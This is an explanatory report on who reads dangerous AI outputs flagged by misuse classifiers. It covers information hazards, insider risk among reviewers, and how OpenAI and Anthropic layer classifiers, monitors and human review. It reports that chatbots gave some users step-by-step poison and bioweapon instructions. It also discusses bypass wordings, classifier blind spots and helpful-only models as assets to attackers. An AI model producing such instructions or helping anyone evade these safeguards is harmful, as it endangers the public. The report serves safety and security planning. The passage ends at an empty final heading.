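# Who may read dangerous AI outputs: information hazards, insider risk and the human review of AI misuse

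## Why people have to read dangerous AI outputs

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer questions on almost any subject, including microbiology and computer security. The companies that make them forbid their use for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Software does most of the enforcement by scanning conversations and blocking many dangerous answers. It also marks some requests and the model's answers to them as possible breaches of policy, and this report calls each such pair a *flagged exchange*. Somebody may then have to read the exchange and decide what it is and what should follow. That person is a *reviewer*, regardless of who employs them.

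If the model gave a correct answer about making a toxin, the reviewer now has that answer too, and so does any colleague or outside scientist the reviewer consults. Reviewing misuse therefore spreads some of the information it is meant to contain. Specialists call this an *information hazard*, a risk that arises from spreading true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. These extra readers are few compared with the general public, and a company can choose and supervise them, but no company has yet found a way to do without them.

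### From request to decision

Suppose a user asks why a respiratory virus is growing poorly in the laboratory and what to change. A vaccine researcher or someone planning an attack might ask this. Biologists call such knowledge dual-use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model in September, lists this kind of help among the things OpenAI restricts for ordinary users.

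The model is the first barrier. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse such requests or answer them safely, and in the company's own tests it responded safely to 99.8% of the severe biology prompts and 97% of the dual-use ones.

The model is backed up by *classifiers*, automated systems that score requests or answers and can block them, log them or pass them on. OpenAI runs a fast classifier over every conversation to check only whether the topic is biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it is, the conversation goes to a slower "safety reasoner", a model trained to classify answers by type of threat and block those it ranks as high-risk. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a classifier that monitors the model's internal activity while it generates an answer. If that activity looks suspicious, the text stops appearing on the user's screen until a separate check has finished. All of these checks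 run in real time, without a human reader.

People can become involved when OpenAI reviews a whole account rather than a single message. An account that crosses a risk threshold may get a deeper automated review and, "in certain cases", a manual one. OpenAI can then watch the account more closely, tighten its filters, invite the user to apply to a programme for vetted researchers, cut off access to the advanced biology functions, or suspend or ban the user.

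The order of these steps has changed little since 2025. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) already described a blocked answer that triggers automated review, with human review "when needed" and a report to the police in egregious cases. Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, a commentary for the biology programme of the security nonprofit NTI, explained how OpenAI sorted content that year. Red requests had no legitimate purpose, and the system blocked them at once. Yellow requests could be dangerous or scientific and usually got a general reply, while green ones covered basic science. OpenAI estimated that making a weapon would take weeks or months of repeated questions, so it looked for sustained patterns as well as single bad messages, and human readers have to assess those patterns too.

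OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which mostly concerns violence, gives the fullest description of human review. Reviewers look at the exchange, the conversation around it and the account's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, send it up for more detailed human review, or find a breach that leads to a ban. A limited subset of cases goes to in-depth investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Users can appeal, so a case may be reviewed again. The April statement reads as though trained staff assess everything the systems flag, whereas the September system card reserves manual review for certain cases. The two may describe different queues, but OpenAI does not reconcile them.

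Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed work would have altered the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, in ways that affect how it spreads and escapes the immune system. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, so in the narrow sense the safeguard had worked. Staff reviewed the case anyway and noticed that the work was to take place at a military research institute, although the applicants appeared to be civilians. The threat investigation that followed uncovered a reseller platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed its findings to other AI companies and to government authorities, but the operator was back within days.

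The block alone could not have produced any of that follow-up. Even so, Anthropic seems to rely less on routine human reading than OpenAI does. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) describes real-time blocking as central to its defences against chemical and biological misuse. The company had also planned to run slower, more accurate classifiers over past conversations, but it "de-emphasized" this because the results were not actionable enough. The report describes no standing team that reads blocked exchanges one by one. Anthropic's investigators read, sometimes a great deal, once something has caught their attention.

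### The decisions that still go to people

Intent is the hardest of them. Two of the five biology cases that Anthropic describes involved researchers who used Claude to work on venoms and toxins, mostly with the stated goal of developing medicines. The classifier let most of the work through because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons. The company concluded that in highly technical dual-use work "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", since the text does not reliably reveal what the user wants. In one of the two cases, the telling detail was an instruction to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports to a national research programme, which means little until someone reads it alongside the rest of the account.

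A reviewer who must judge a pattern has to read more than the flagged message. In another of Anthropic's cases, a researcher planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The drawback is that anyone who reconstructs such a project learns more about it than a single answer would reveal.

Legitimate researchers also need protection from the filters' mistakes. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. But real attackers are rare, so most of the requests it blocks could still be harmless. If ten of 100,000 biology requests were malicious, a system with those rates would block about eight of them, along with some 4,700 harmless requests. Ordinary traffic differs from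 a test set, and the true proportions could be much better, but the example shows why a company cannot simply ban everyone it blocks. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and accepts that its systems may flag valuable defensive work.

Someone also has to judge whether the answer was right, because a working recipe is a much bigger problem than a confident but useless one, and the company needs to know how urgently to repair its safeguards. Few people can make that judgement. When OpenAI hired experts in breaking AI safeguards, it found that most of them lacked the biological knowledge to judge how harmful an answer was. Most biologists had no experience of breaking models, so OpenAI paired the two groups. Anthropic's staff made a similar judgement about the bird-flu researcher, estimating after a detailed examination that Claude's help had been mostly clerical.

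How much a reviewer has to read depends on the decision. A reviewer can often ban a user based on the request alone, without studying the answer. Checking whether the answer is accurate requires reading and understanding the dangerous part, so the people best able to check it are also the best able to use it.

### Who reads, and who produces the material

Trust-and-safety staff review the daily queue of flagged exchanges of every kind, from threats of violence to fraud, and apply the company's policies to them. OpenAI's "trained personnel" appear to belong to this group. Threat investigators work on fewer cases in more depth and link accounts to one another and to real institutions, as Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team did in the chikungunya case.

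A company brings in outside scientists and security experts when it needs knowledge it lacks or wants a second opinion. They also help to calibrate its automated misuse monitors. Subject-matter experts checked the examples OpenAI uses to test its monitors, and some of those examples derive from borderline conversations with real users. So people may read a conversation to measure how well a monitor works, long after the company has decided what to do about the user.

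The last group works for *outsourcing firms*, often called business-process-outsourcing firms or BPOs, which supply staff to do another company's work. Social media companies have long used such firms to moderate posts. It is much harder to establish whether outsourced staff also read flagged biology exchanges for AI companies, because "trained personnel" could mean either employees or contractors.

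Two other groups see hazardous answers, though neither polices misuse. Red-teamers attack a model on its maker's behalf to find its weaknesses. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, was doing this for an AI company before a product's release when the chatbot told him how to plan a massacre, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). The second group is outsiders whom Anthropic pays for successful attacks, up to $45,000 for a new method that works across many questions. An average of more than 100 people a month took part between May 2025 and the February report. Under a confidentiality agreement, they try to get the model to answer eight harmful biology questions set by the company. Software grades whether the answers are informative, so no employee has to read them for grading.

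Data contractors, usually hired through a vendor, talk to a model or rate its answers to produce training or test data. Some have advanced scientific training.

Red-teamers and data contractors produce hazardous exchanges as part of their job. Reviewers read exchanges that strangers have produced, and have to make a decision without knowing the user's purpose. Sometimes contractors' exchanges need review too. After Anthropic discovered that its biology filters had been off for contractors' chats, its staff had to read 92 of the transcripts to look for misuse, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

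### The ChatGPT exchanges of 2025

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal published the most detailed public account so far of people reading answers like these. According to Pearl's (2026) summary for the technology site Gizmodo, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons. A poisoner threatens far fewer people than someone with a contagious pathogen. Pearl places the requests in summer 2025, while The Decoder's summary of the same report, *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, dates them from that summer onwards.

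Some users received step-by-step guides that, according to employees, a high-school biology student could follow. Staff kept finding such answers after the release of GPT-5, which OpenAI had internally flagged as high-risk because it might help people with little education create biological hazards. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate", in the Journal's words. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities, and The Decoder notes that the law did not require it to. The company told the Journal that it refers requests to the police when it considers the danger credible and real.

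Filters and refusals had failed often enough that someone had to read the outputs to find out what the model had told people, and only a specialist could say whether it was true. By the end of the review, OpenAI's employees and the specialists had seen the working instructions as well as the users. The Journal later learned of the verdict from "people familiar with the matter". Neither summary suggests that anyone passed on the instructions themselves. But the confidential review became a newspaper story within about a year, so a company planning one should assume that some of those involved will talk about it.

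Pearl doubts that chatbots yet add much to what people can learn from a reliable book. If Pearl is right, a leaked answer from 2025 would have done limited damage. The argument weakens as models improve, and it never applied well to the rare answer that solves a problem not solved in books.

### How little companies disclose

OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and owe a duty of confidentiality. In the documents discussed here, it does not say how many reviewers it has, who employs them, how many know any biology, or what checks they pass before they see flagged exchanges. It also does not publish an escalation rate, the share of exchanges that its automated systems send to a person. Anthropic names its Threat Intelligence team but does not give its size, and it withholds parts of its risk report on public-safety grounds.

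Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a list of the people who read the worst answers would help anyone hoping to bribe or threaten one of them. A headcount or a description of the vetting would be far less risky, and Anthropic already publishes comparable figures about outsiders. It releases a monthly count of red-teamers, and it discloses that one life-sciences company may have up to 10,000 exemptions from the biology filters and that a few hundred other users hold exemptions after manual vetting. It gives no such number for the staff who read what the filters catch.

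## What makes a flagged exchange dangerous to pass around

Limiting who may read a flagged exchange makes sense only if an extra reader can lead to harm, and for most exchanges that is unlikely. *Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), defines information hazards to include the risk from harmful knowledge that may spread, as well as from knowledge that already has. By that definition, a reviewer who has read a working recipe is part of the hazard even if they have told nobody, because they could remember it and take it outside the company.

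Bostrom classifies information hazards partly by what gets passed on. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint for a nuclear weapon. With an idea hazard, the general approach is enough, because a well-prepared developer can work out the details from it. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent possibility that is already public. One flagged exchange can contain all three. The model's answer may supply the data, the user's question may contain an idea that had never occurred to the reviewer, and the flag draws attention to both.

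Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, applied Bostrom's definition to biology, where they saw security concerns shifting from physical materials to knowledge. They could not cleanly separate safe knowledge from dangerous knowledge, since much of it has good uses and builds on open research. Their main test for highly hazardous information is whether it adds significantly to the harm people could do with what is already widely available. They also compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. One piece is of little use to someone who lacks many of the others, and the hardest piece to find is the most dangerous one to share. That piece may be practical know-how rather than an experimental result.

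### Disturbing and private content

A graphic description of torture can distress whoever reads it, which Bostrom calls a psychological reaction hazard. A user's confession or medical history can humiliate the user if it gets out, which is an embarrassment hazard. A method for making a toxin may leave the reader unmoved and reveal nothing about the user, but somebody could later use it to poison strangers.

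A review team's manager has to distinguish these harms, because a precaution against one can make another worse. The manager can limit how much disturbing material each reviewer sees by dividing it among more of them, but doing the same with a toxin method increases the number of people who know it. Deleting the user's name protects privacy but leaves the method intact. Some exchanges need several precautions at once. If a user asks how to poison a named relative, the request is disturbing and private, and the answer may be hazardous.

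### The properties that set the danger

Most biology is safe to discuss. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tried to define the small part that is not. The team, based at SecureBio, had 15 specialists write 542 questions for testing what AI models refuse, and sorted them by danger. The 249 most dangerous cover topics such as obtaining high-risk pathogens or evading the checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Another 149 ask for detailed methods that verified researchers might legitimately need. The remaining 144 include questions about general or widely known facts on risky subjects, which a model should always answer. The danger of an exchange therefore depends much more on how specific its operational detail is than on whether it names a pathogen. Marshall and colleagues would require extra vetting even of biosecurity professionals before giving them a model that answers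 the most dangerous questions. Reviewers who handle failed refusals may read answers to questions of this kind.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities, gives similar examples of risky detail: how to acquire a weapon, how to complete a critical step of an attack, and little-known facts about particular pathogens. But more skilled readers need less detail, and Bostrom's well-prepared developer needs only the idea.

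A detailed answer also has to be correct to be dangerous. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use leading AI models with the safety classifiers off, and the others had only the internet. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner, but the models often named the wrong ones, so the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates.

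Correct details add little danger if anyone can look them up, but novelty is hard to judge. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice, which raised fears about smallpox. Lewis and colleagues recount that some experts opposed publication, while another group at the same institution thought the result predictable. AI makes novelty even harder to judge, because an answer can be new as a whole even if each fact in it has already been published. Sandbrink (2023) points out in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* that language models can combine knowledge from many sources, fit it to a beginner's level and raise points the user did not know to ask about.

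Some information is also much easier to act on. Lewis and colleagues note that even perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons is useful only to large, state-like actors, whereas one person could exploit a flaw in a banking program. Using biological information can take money, time, equipment and *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people seldom write down. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the barrier is falling in places, as AI agents can increasingly carry out some biological design work on their own, according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*.

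Cyber differs most from the other fields in how long information stays useful. Knowledge of a software flaw loses most of its value once users have installed the maker's fix. No such fix exists for a laboratory method, and Lewis and colleagues warn that biological information can grow more hazardous when a technique it relies on becomes cheaper.

| | Biology | Chemistry | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
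| Specificity | An expert may need only an idea, a novice exact steps | Exact conditions usually matter more than the idea | A hint shows a skilled attacker where to look; others need finished code |
| Correctness | Slow and costly to test | Quicker to test, but dangerous for the tester | Often testable within minutes |
| Novelty | Much is public, but practical know-how is scarcer | The best-known agents are decades old | A flaw unknown to the software's maker is worth most |
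| Ease of acting | Takes a laboratory, materials and skill | Takes equipment and materials in quantity | May take one person with a computer |
| Useful life | Years, sometimes with growing danger | Years | Until users install a fix |

Most of the table is inferred from how the fields work. Lewis and colleagues contrast biology with cyber in only one sentence, and Sandbrink says little about chemistry except that biological agents may be riskier because some are contagious. If the inference is right, a reviewer's knowledge of one software flaw is most dangerous in the first days or weeks, while a biologist who leaves the company after five years may still remember a method that works. Biology also differs in how severe the harm could be. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) singles out the field partly because a virus could spread far beyond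 the initial target.

### What a review queue adds

A flagged exchange that reveals little on its own can be more useful to an attacker as part of a collection. Bostrom observes that attackers face an enormous search for the most promising method, and that anyone who narrows the search does part of their work. The better defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. A review queue narrows the search in the same way, because classifiers select the conversations that look dangerous from a vast number and reviewers then discard the false alarms. The queue also brings together what Lewis and colleagues call puzzle pieces, from users who have no connection to each other.

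Some of those pieces are successful bypasses, the wordings and tricks that got a model to answer when it should have refused. Someone who knows a bypass doesn't need to memorise a recipe, because the model will produce recipes on demand until the company blocks the bypass. Anthropic offers $45,000 for a new method, which gives some idea of what a good one is worth. Marshall and colleagues warn of people who put their questions to several models and exploit the differences in what each will answer, and a file of one company's failures would show such people where to start.

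This *aggregation effect* depends on the stage of review at which a person reads the material. The raw queue probably consists mostly of false alarms, so an ill-intentioned reader would have to search through them for anything useful. The file of confirmed breaches is much smaller, and colleagues have already removed the false alarms from it.

The *confirmation effect* comes from the reviewer's verdict. Suppose a novice has eight plausible versions of a method, only one of which works. Trying them in random order would take four and a half attempts on average. If each attempt lasts a month, an expert's tick beside the right version saves about three and a half months, even though it adds no biological information. Anthropic similarly argues that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and that an advanced AI model may serve as a guide to what is reliable.

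Companies also generate verdicts like these when they test their models. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes how Google asked specialists to judge whether two versions of Gemini could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Anyone with both the answers and the marks from such a test would know which answers to trust. A correction reveals more than a mark, because explaining why a step would fail provides much of what someone needs to fix the method.

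All this assumes that experts can tell good answers from bad ones. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, doubt that experts can still do so reliably. They cite a test of virology troubleshooting on which the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even within their own specialities. If models are that much better, an expert's approval is weaker evidence that an answer is right, and a novice might get an equally good second opinion from another model. This weakens the confirmation effect but doesn't make the exchange any safer, because an answer that needs no checking is already more dangerous.

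### The argument for limiting readers

The case for restricting access to a flagged exchange has four premises: the exchange gives real help towards causing harm, the reader could not easily get that help elsewhere, the reader can retain it, and some reader might act on it or leak it. If any one of these barely holds, there is little danger, however strongly the others hold.

Laboratory results are mixed on how much AI would help an attacker. They partly support sceptics, who say that attackers lack skill more than information. When Hong and colleagues pooled their data after the trial, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI was a hindrance, to 2.62. Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on computer-based biology tasks, where novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices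 with only the internet and beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. When Anthropic had participants plan how to acquire a biological weapon, those who could use Claude without safeguards made substantially fewer critical mistakes.

These trials used models from 2025 or earlier, so they may understate what AI can do now. They may also overstate the danger of passing a transcript around, because the participants could keep asking questions, while someone with a leaked transcript has only the text unless another model will explain it. Better evidence will be hard to get. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that researchers often have to test harmless substitutes for the real tasks, because weapons studies could break national security laws or international treaties.

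**No easy alternative.** The argument that a flagged exchange is dangerous is often weakest here, because so much is already public. Pearl's doubt that chatbots add much to a reliable book applies equally to a leaked transcript. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes how al-Qaeda's deputy leader started an anthrax programme in 2001 after studying Western biomedical publications. The group built a rudimentary laboratory, but the large-scale attack it planned never happened. The open literature was enough to start the programme but evidently not to complete it. A leaked transcript still matters if it gives such a group information it could not find or could not recognise as correct.

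A harder objection is that guarding a transcript achieves little if AI companies' own chatbots will give anyone the same information. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information from models despite the safeguards. Safeguards have since become stricter, at least at some companies, which makes the rare answer that gets past them more valuable.

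Showing an exchange to experts may add no risk if it falls within their narrow speciality, because they already know what it contains. But a bacteriologist may learn a good deal from an exchange about viruses. A reviewer with no training in biology would learn even more and could do less with it, but could pass it on to someone who could use it.

**Retention.** Few people could memorise a long genetic sequence or a thousand lines of code, and a reviewer who reads hundreds of exchanges a week will forget most of them. Blocking downloads and printing therefore gives some protection against Bostrom's data hazards. It does much less against idea hazards, because the insight that fixes a failing experiment may fit in one sentence, and a reader who understands it will remember it without trying. A reviewer can also get around many copying controls by photographing the screen with a phone. Removing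 the dangerous passage before anyone reads it would work better, provided the reviewer's decision does not depend on that passage.

A reviewer could leak a flagged exchange or act on it. Almost every reviewer will do neither, but the chance that at least one will grows with the number of readers. If each of *n* readers independently has a probability *p* of leaking or misusing an exchange, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a thousand, that chance is about 2% for 20 readers and about 18% for 200. Nobody knows the true value of *p*, and it surely varies with the person and the material. A leak need not cause harm. Lewis and colleagues point out that information that is hazardous in the hands of a rogue state can be harmless in those of a would-be terrorist who lacks the means to use it.

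Even if all four premises hold, restriction has drawbacks. Lewis and colleagues describe researchers who reported a new type of botulinum toxin in 2013 and withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin seemed to work against it. Withholding the sequence limited how many laboratories could develop a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories received samples, their findings on the sequence and the antitoxins contradicted the original reports. A review team that lets only one expert see an exchange runs a similar risk, because nobody else can catch that expert's mistakes.

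### Three invented cases

Suppose a classifier flags a conversation in which a student asks how a well-known toxin affects the body, and the model gives the explanation found in any pharmacology textbook. The answer is correct and won't go out of date, but it offers no method and anyone can find it in a library. Marshall and colleagues would want a model to answer such questions. Basic knowledge can occasionally matter. Sandbrink mentions the theory that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed with one biological agent partly because its lead scientist misunderstood an elementary point, which ChatGPT could readily explain by 2023. But withholding the transcript from reviewers would not keep such knowledge from anyone, so ordinary staff can read it with no more secrecy than the student's privacy requires.

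In the next case, a user describes a laboratory procedure that keeps failing and would help to make a dangerous pathogen. The model identifies the mistake and supplies a corrected protocol. General descriptions of the procedure are public, but the correction is not, and it may be the hardest part to find. It is also short enough to remember and could stay useful for years. A general reviewer can ban the user based on the request alone. If the company needs to know whether the correction would work, it has to ask a specialist. If the specialist confirms that it would, the file containing that verdict is more dangerous than the original exchange. The company therefore has good reason to allow very few readers and to store the verdict apart from the protocol.

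The last user has persuaded the model to write a working exploit, which is code that breaks into a system, in this case through a flaw in widely used software that the software's maker does not know about. A reviewer can confirm within minutes, on an isolated computer, that the code works. Anyone who copied it could use it the same day, without a laboratory or special materials, so at first this exchange may need tighter control than the protocol. But the AI company can shorten the period of danger by telling the software's maker about the flaw. Doing so adds readers, but it fits Lewis and colleagues' advice to disclose information in the way that most disadvantages bad actors. Once most users have installed the fix, the exploit needs little protection, but the wording that got the model to write it stays dangerous until the AI company has repaired its own safeguards.

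## The reviewer as an insider

Reviewers have permission to enter a review queue, so the passwords that keep strangers out don't stop them. Security specialists call people with this kind of access *insiders*. *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, applies the word to anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. This includes contractors, vendors and people who have left. CISA defines an insider threat as the potential for an insider to harm the organisation through that access or knowledge, deliberately or not.

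For a review team, harm to the organisation is a smaller worry than harm to the public. A leaked toxin method would mostly hurt strangers, and the company might never learn where the poisoner got it. CISA also counts former staff as insiders, which matters because the company can no longer see how they use what they remember.

### How a reviewer could come to do harm

Most insiders who steal seem not to have planned to when they took the job. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) studied 83 people convicted of taking material from the US Department of Defense without permission. In 74 cases, it found no evidence that the person had chosen the job in order to steal. Trouble at work, such as a demotion or a revoked clearance, contributed to the decision in 20 cases. Money was the most common motive, which the researchers attributed more to greed than to debt.

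A careless insider has no motive to do harm. CISA distinguishes negligence, where someone knows the rules and ignores them, from accidents such as mistyping an email address. A negligent reviewer might paste an answer into a private notes app, or ask a friend with a chemistry degree whether it looks right. Senior people can be careless too. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, recall that John Deutch handled highly sensitive classified information on an insecure, internet-connected computer while director of the CIA. Working from home makes carelessness easier, and CISA expanded its advice on remote work when it revised its main insider-threat guide in September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*.

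Outsiders can also bribe or coerce someone who would otherwise have stayed honest. Jaros and colleagues counted 24 people whom an outsider had approached and 47 who had offered their services. Real or perceived blackmail played a part in five cases. Bunn and Sagan describe a 2004 robbery in Northern Ireland in which thieves kidnapped the families of two managers at the Northern Bank. The vault opened only if two managers worked together, so the thieves coerced both and left with £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one manager as a willing participant, but the court acquitted him. Checking the managers' characters could not have removed the threat to their families.

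Finally, some people take the job to gain access to the material. Charles Littlejohn applied to work as a consultant at the US tax authority intending to obtain and disclose tax returns, according to the prosecutors' memorandum in Tax Notes' *United States v. Charles Edward Littlejohn* (2024). He gave news organisations the tax data of thousands of Americans. Only nine of the 83 defence cases involved infiltrators, who include people hired under false identities. But the 83 cases cover only people who were caught, and careful infiltrators may be the hardest to catch.

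### What a reviewer can reach

The damage any of these people could do depends on the access their employer has given them. AI companies do not publish their reviewers' permissions, so the ranking below, from least to most dangerous, is an inference from how review works.

| Access | What a malicious reviewer gains | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of one exchange | One answer, which may be wrong or useless | The reviewer does not choose the subject and has to remember the details |
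| Search over the whole queue | The most useful answers that any user has obtained | The reviewer still has to remember them, and searches can leave a log |
| Export rights | Exact copies of code, sequences and long protocols | The queue holds only what users have asked about |
| Knowledge of what escapes detection | New answers, obtained later from an ordinary account | It lasts until the company repairs the weakness |
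| Use of a model without safeguards | Answers to the reviewer's own questions, with follow-up | Only the model's abilities and the company's monitoring of its staff |

The order can change with the material, since one exchange that contains a working exploit for an unknown flaw may be worth more than a thousand exported false alarms. Reading without exporting can also do harm. Ten of the people Jaros and colleagues studied took nothing out physically but memorised the information for later.

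A reviewer's knowledge of what escapes detection is a greater risk than exported files because it outlasts them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) discusses this risk for outside evaluators, who test a model for its maker. Evaluators who can retrain a model and examine its safety classifiers would learn how to bypass its safeguards and where the classifiers are weak, and this information could help an attacker if it leaked. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and think that audit trails, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements can contain most of the risk. Reviewers learn some of the same things when they see which conversations the system flagged late or for the wrong reason.

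Using a model without safeguards is a different kind of access from reading other people's exchanges. Developers keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which haven't been trained to refuse requests, mainly to measure what a model can do. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) cites one that Anthropic used in a virology trial, and warns that insiders could misuse internal models on a large scale without any of the usual safeguards. Someone reading exchanges sees only the answers to questions other people asked, while someone using a helpful-only model can have it suggest why a step failed, adapt the method to the equipment at hand, explain it again more simply, or write an exploit that has never appeared in any review queue. Most reviewers don't need such a model because they can judge an exchange from its text, so a company can withhold it from them without slowing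 review much.

### Two cases from cybersecurity

No public case shows a reviewer at an AI company selling a flagged exchange. The closest parallels in recent court records come from cybersecurity, where people with trusted access to dangerous or confidential information sold it.

Peter Williams was general manager of a US defence contractor that developed exploits exclusively for the US government and selected allies. CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits* identifies the contractor as Trenchant, a unit of L3Harris, and reports that Williams had earlier served in Australia's signals intelligence agency. Between April 2022 and August 2025 he used his access to the company's secure network to steal at least eight exploit components, which he sold to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. According to the Department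 of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, the contracts promised him an initial payment and further payments for follow-on support. He received $1.3 million, and his employer lost $35 million. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, he kept dealing with the broker after the FBI had interviewed him about the thefts.

Williams had far more access than an ordinary reviewer would, but a reviewer who comes across a working exploit could sell it in the same market. Brokers openly advertise to buy such exploits, whereas a biologist with a dangerous protocol would probably have to search for a customer and risk meeting an undercover agent.

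The other case involves ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Angelo Martino worked for a company that negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of their victims. From April 2023, a gang called BlackCat paid him for his clients' confidential negotiating positions and used them to extract larger ransoms from five clients, according to the Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. Martino also conspired with two other security professionals, Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin, to attack more victims with BlackCat's software. The gang took 20% of each ransom, and one victim paid about $1.2 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty in December 2025 and received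 four years each. Martino received 70 months in July 2026.

Only the leak of negotiating positions was an abuse of access. In the attacks on other companies, the three men used professional skills they would have had in any job. The leak is therefore the better comparison for a reviewer. The information was short and easy to remember, and Martino needed no technical skill to pass it on, because BlackCat already knew how to use it.

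### The odds in a team of reviewers

In an interview with the Stanford News Service (2017), Sagan called insider threats in national security "low-probability, high-consequence events". A low probability for each person can add up across a large staff. If each person has an independent probability *p* of being malicious, the formula given earlier for leaks, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, also gives the chance that at least one of *N* people is malicious. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, that chance is about 0.2% for 20 people, 4.9% for 500 and 99.3% for 50,000. For small teams it is close to *N* times *p*, so doubling the team nearly doubles the risk. Among 50,000 people, at least one is almost certain to be malicious, and the expected number is five.

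The 1 in 10,000 figure is only an illustration. *Risks to US Critical Infrastructure from Insider Threat* (US Department of Homeland Security, 2013) identifies the lack of detailed and reliable data on insider attacks as a main obstacle to estimating their likelihood. The figure also needs a time period, since people change after they join. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming an insider threat in any one year, a team of 500 has about a 22% chance of having at least one over five years.

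The formula assumes that each reviewer's honesty is independent of the others', which is doubtful. *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, summarises roughly 1,100 malicious insiders from US incidents, most of which reached the federal criminal courts. Of these insiders, 11.5% had colluded with another insider, and outsiders had recruited or induced 14%. If honesty were independent, a malicious reviewer in a team of 20 would have about a 0.2% chance of having a malicious colleague. The court cases cover fraud and sabotage as well as theft, so 11.5% is a poor estimate for reviewers, but it is far higher than 0.2%. Martino's employer hired Martin after the conspiracy had begun. Clustering can also make the formula overestimate the chance that a team contains any malicious reviewers.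 If they always came in pairs, that chance would be about 2.5% for a team of 500. But a rule that two people must open a file together would offer little protection against such a pair.

Self-selection could raise or lower *p*. A job that involves reading about weapons may appeal to someone who wants one, and it also appeals to people who have spent their careers trying to prevent attacks. Nobody has measured which effect is larger among reviewers.

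A malicious reviewer would also be unlikely to carry out a successful attack. If 1 in 10,000 reviewers were malicious, one in 20 of those had the skill to use what they read, and one skilled attempt in ten succeeded, the chance that any given reviewer would become a successful attacker would be 1 in 2 million. Among 50,000 reviewers, the chance of at least one successful attacker would be 2.5%. These fractions are invented too, and they apply only to a reviewer who acts alone. Williams didn't have to attack anyone, because he had a buyer who could find customers.

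Sagan has similarly argued that a larger force of nuclear guards may produce less security. In one database of thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities, guards committed 41% of the insider thefts. Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that such arguments show only that managers should think carefully about numbers, and that extra guards might still bring a substantial benefit. The same is true of reviewers, since the formula covers one drawback of a bigger team and leaves out the benefits.

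### Why organisations miss insiders

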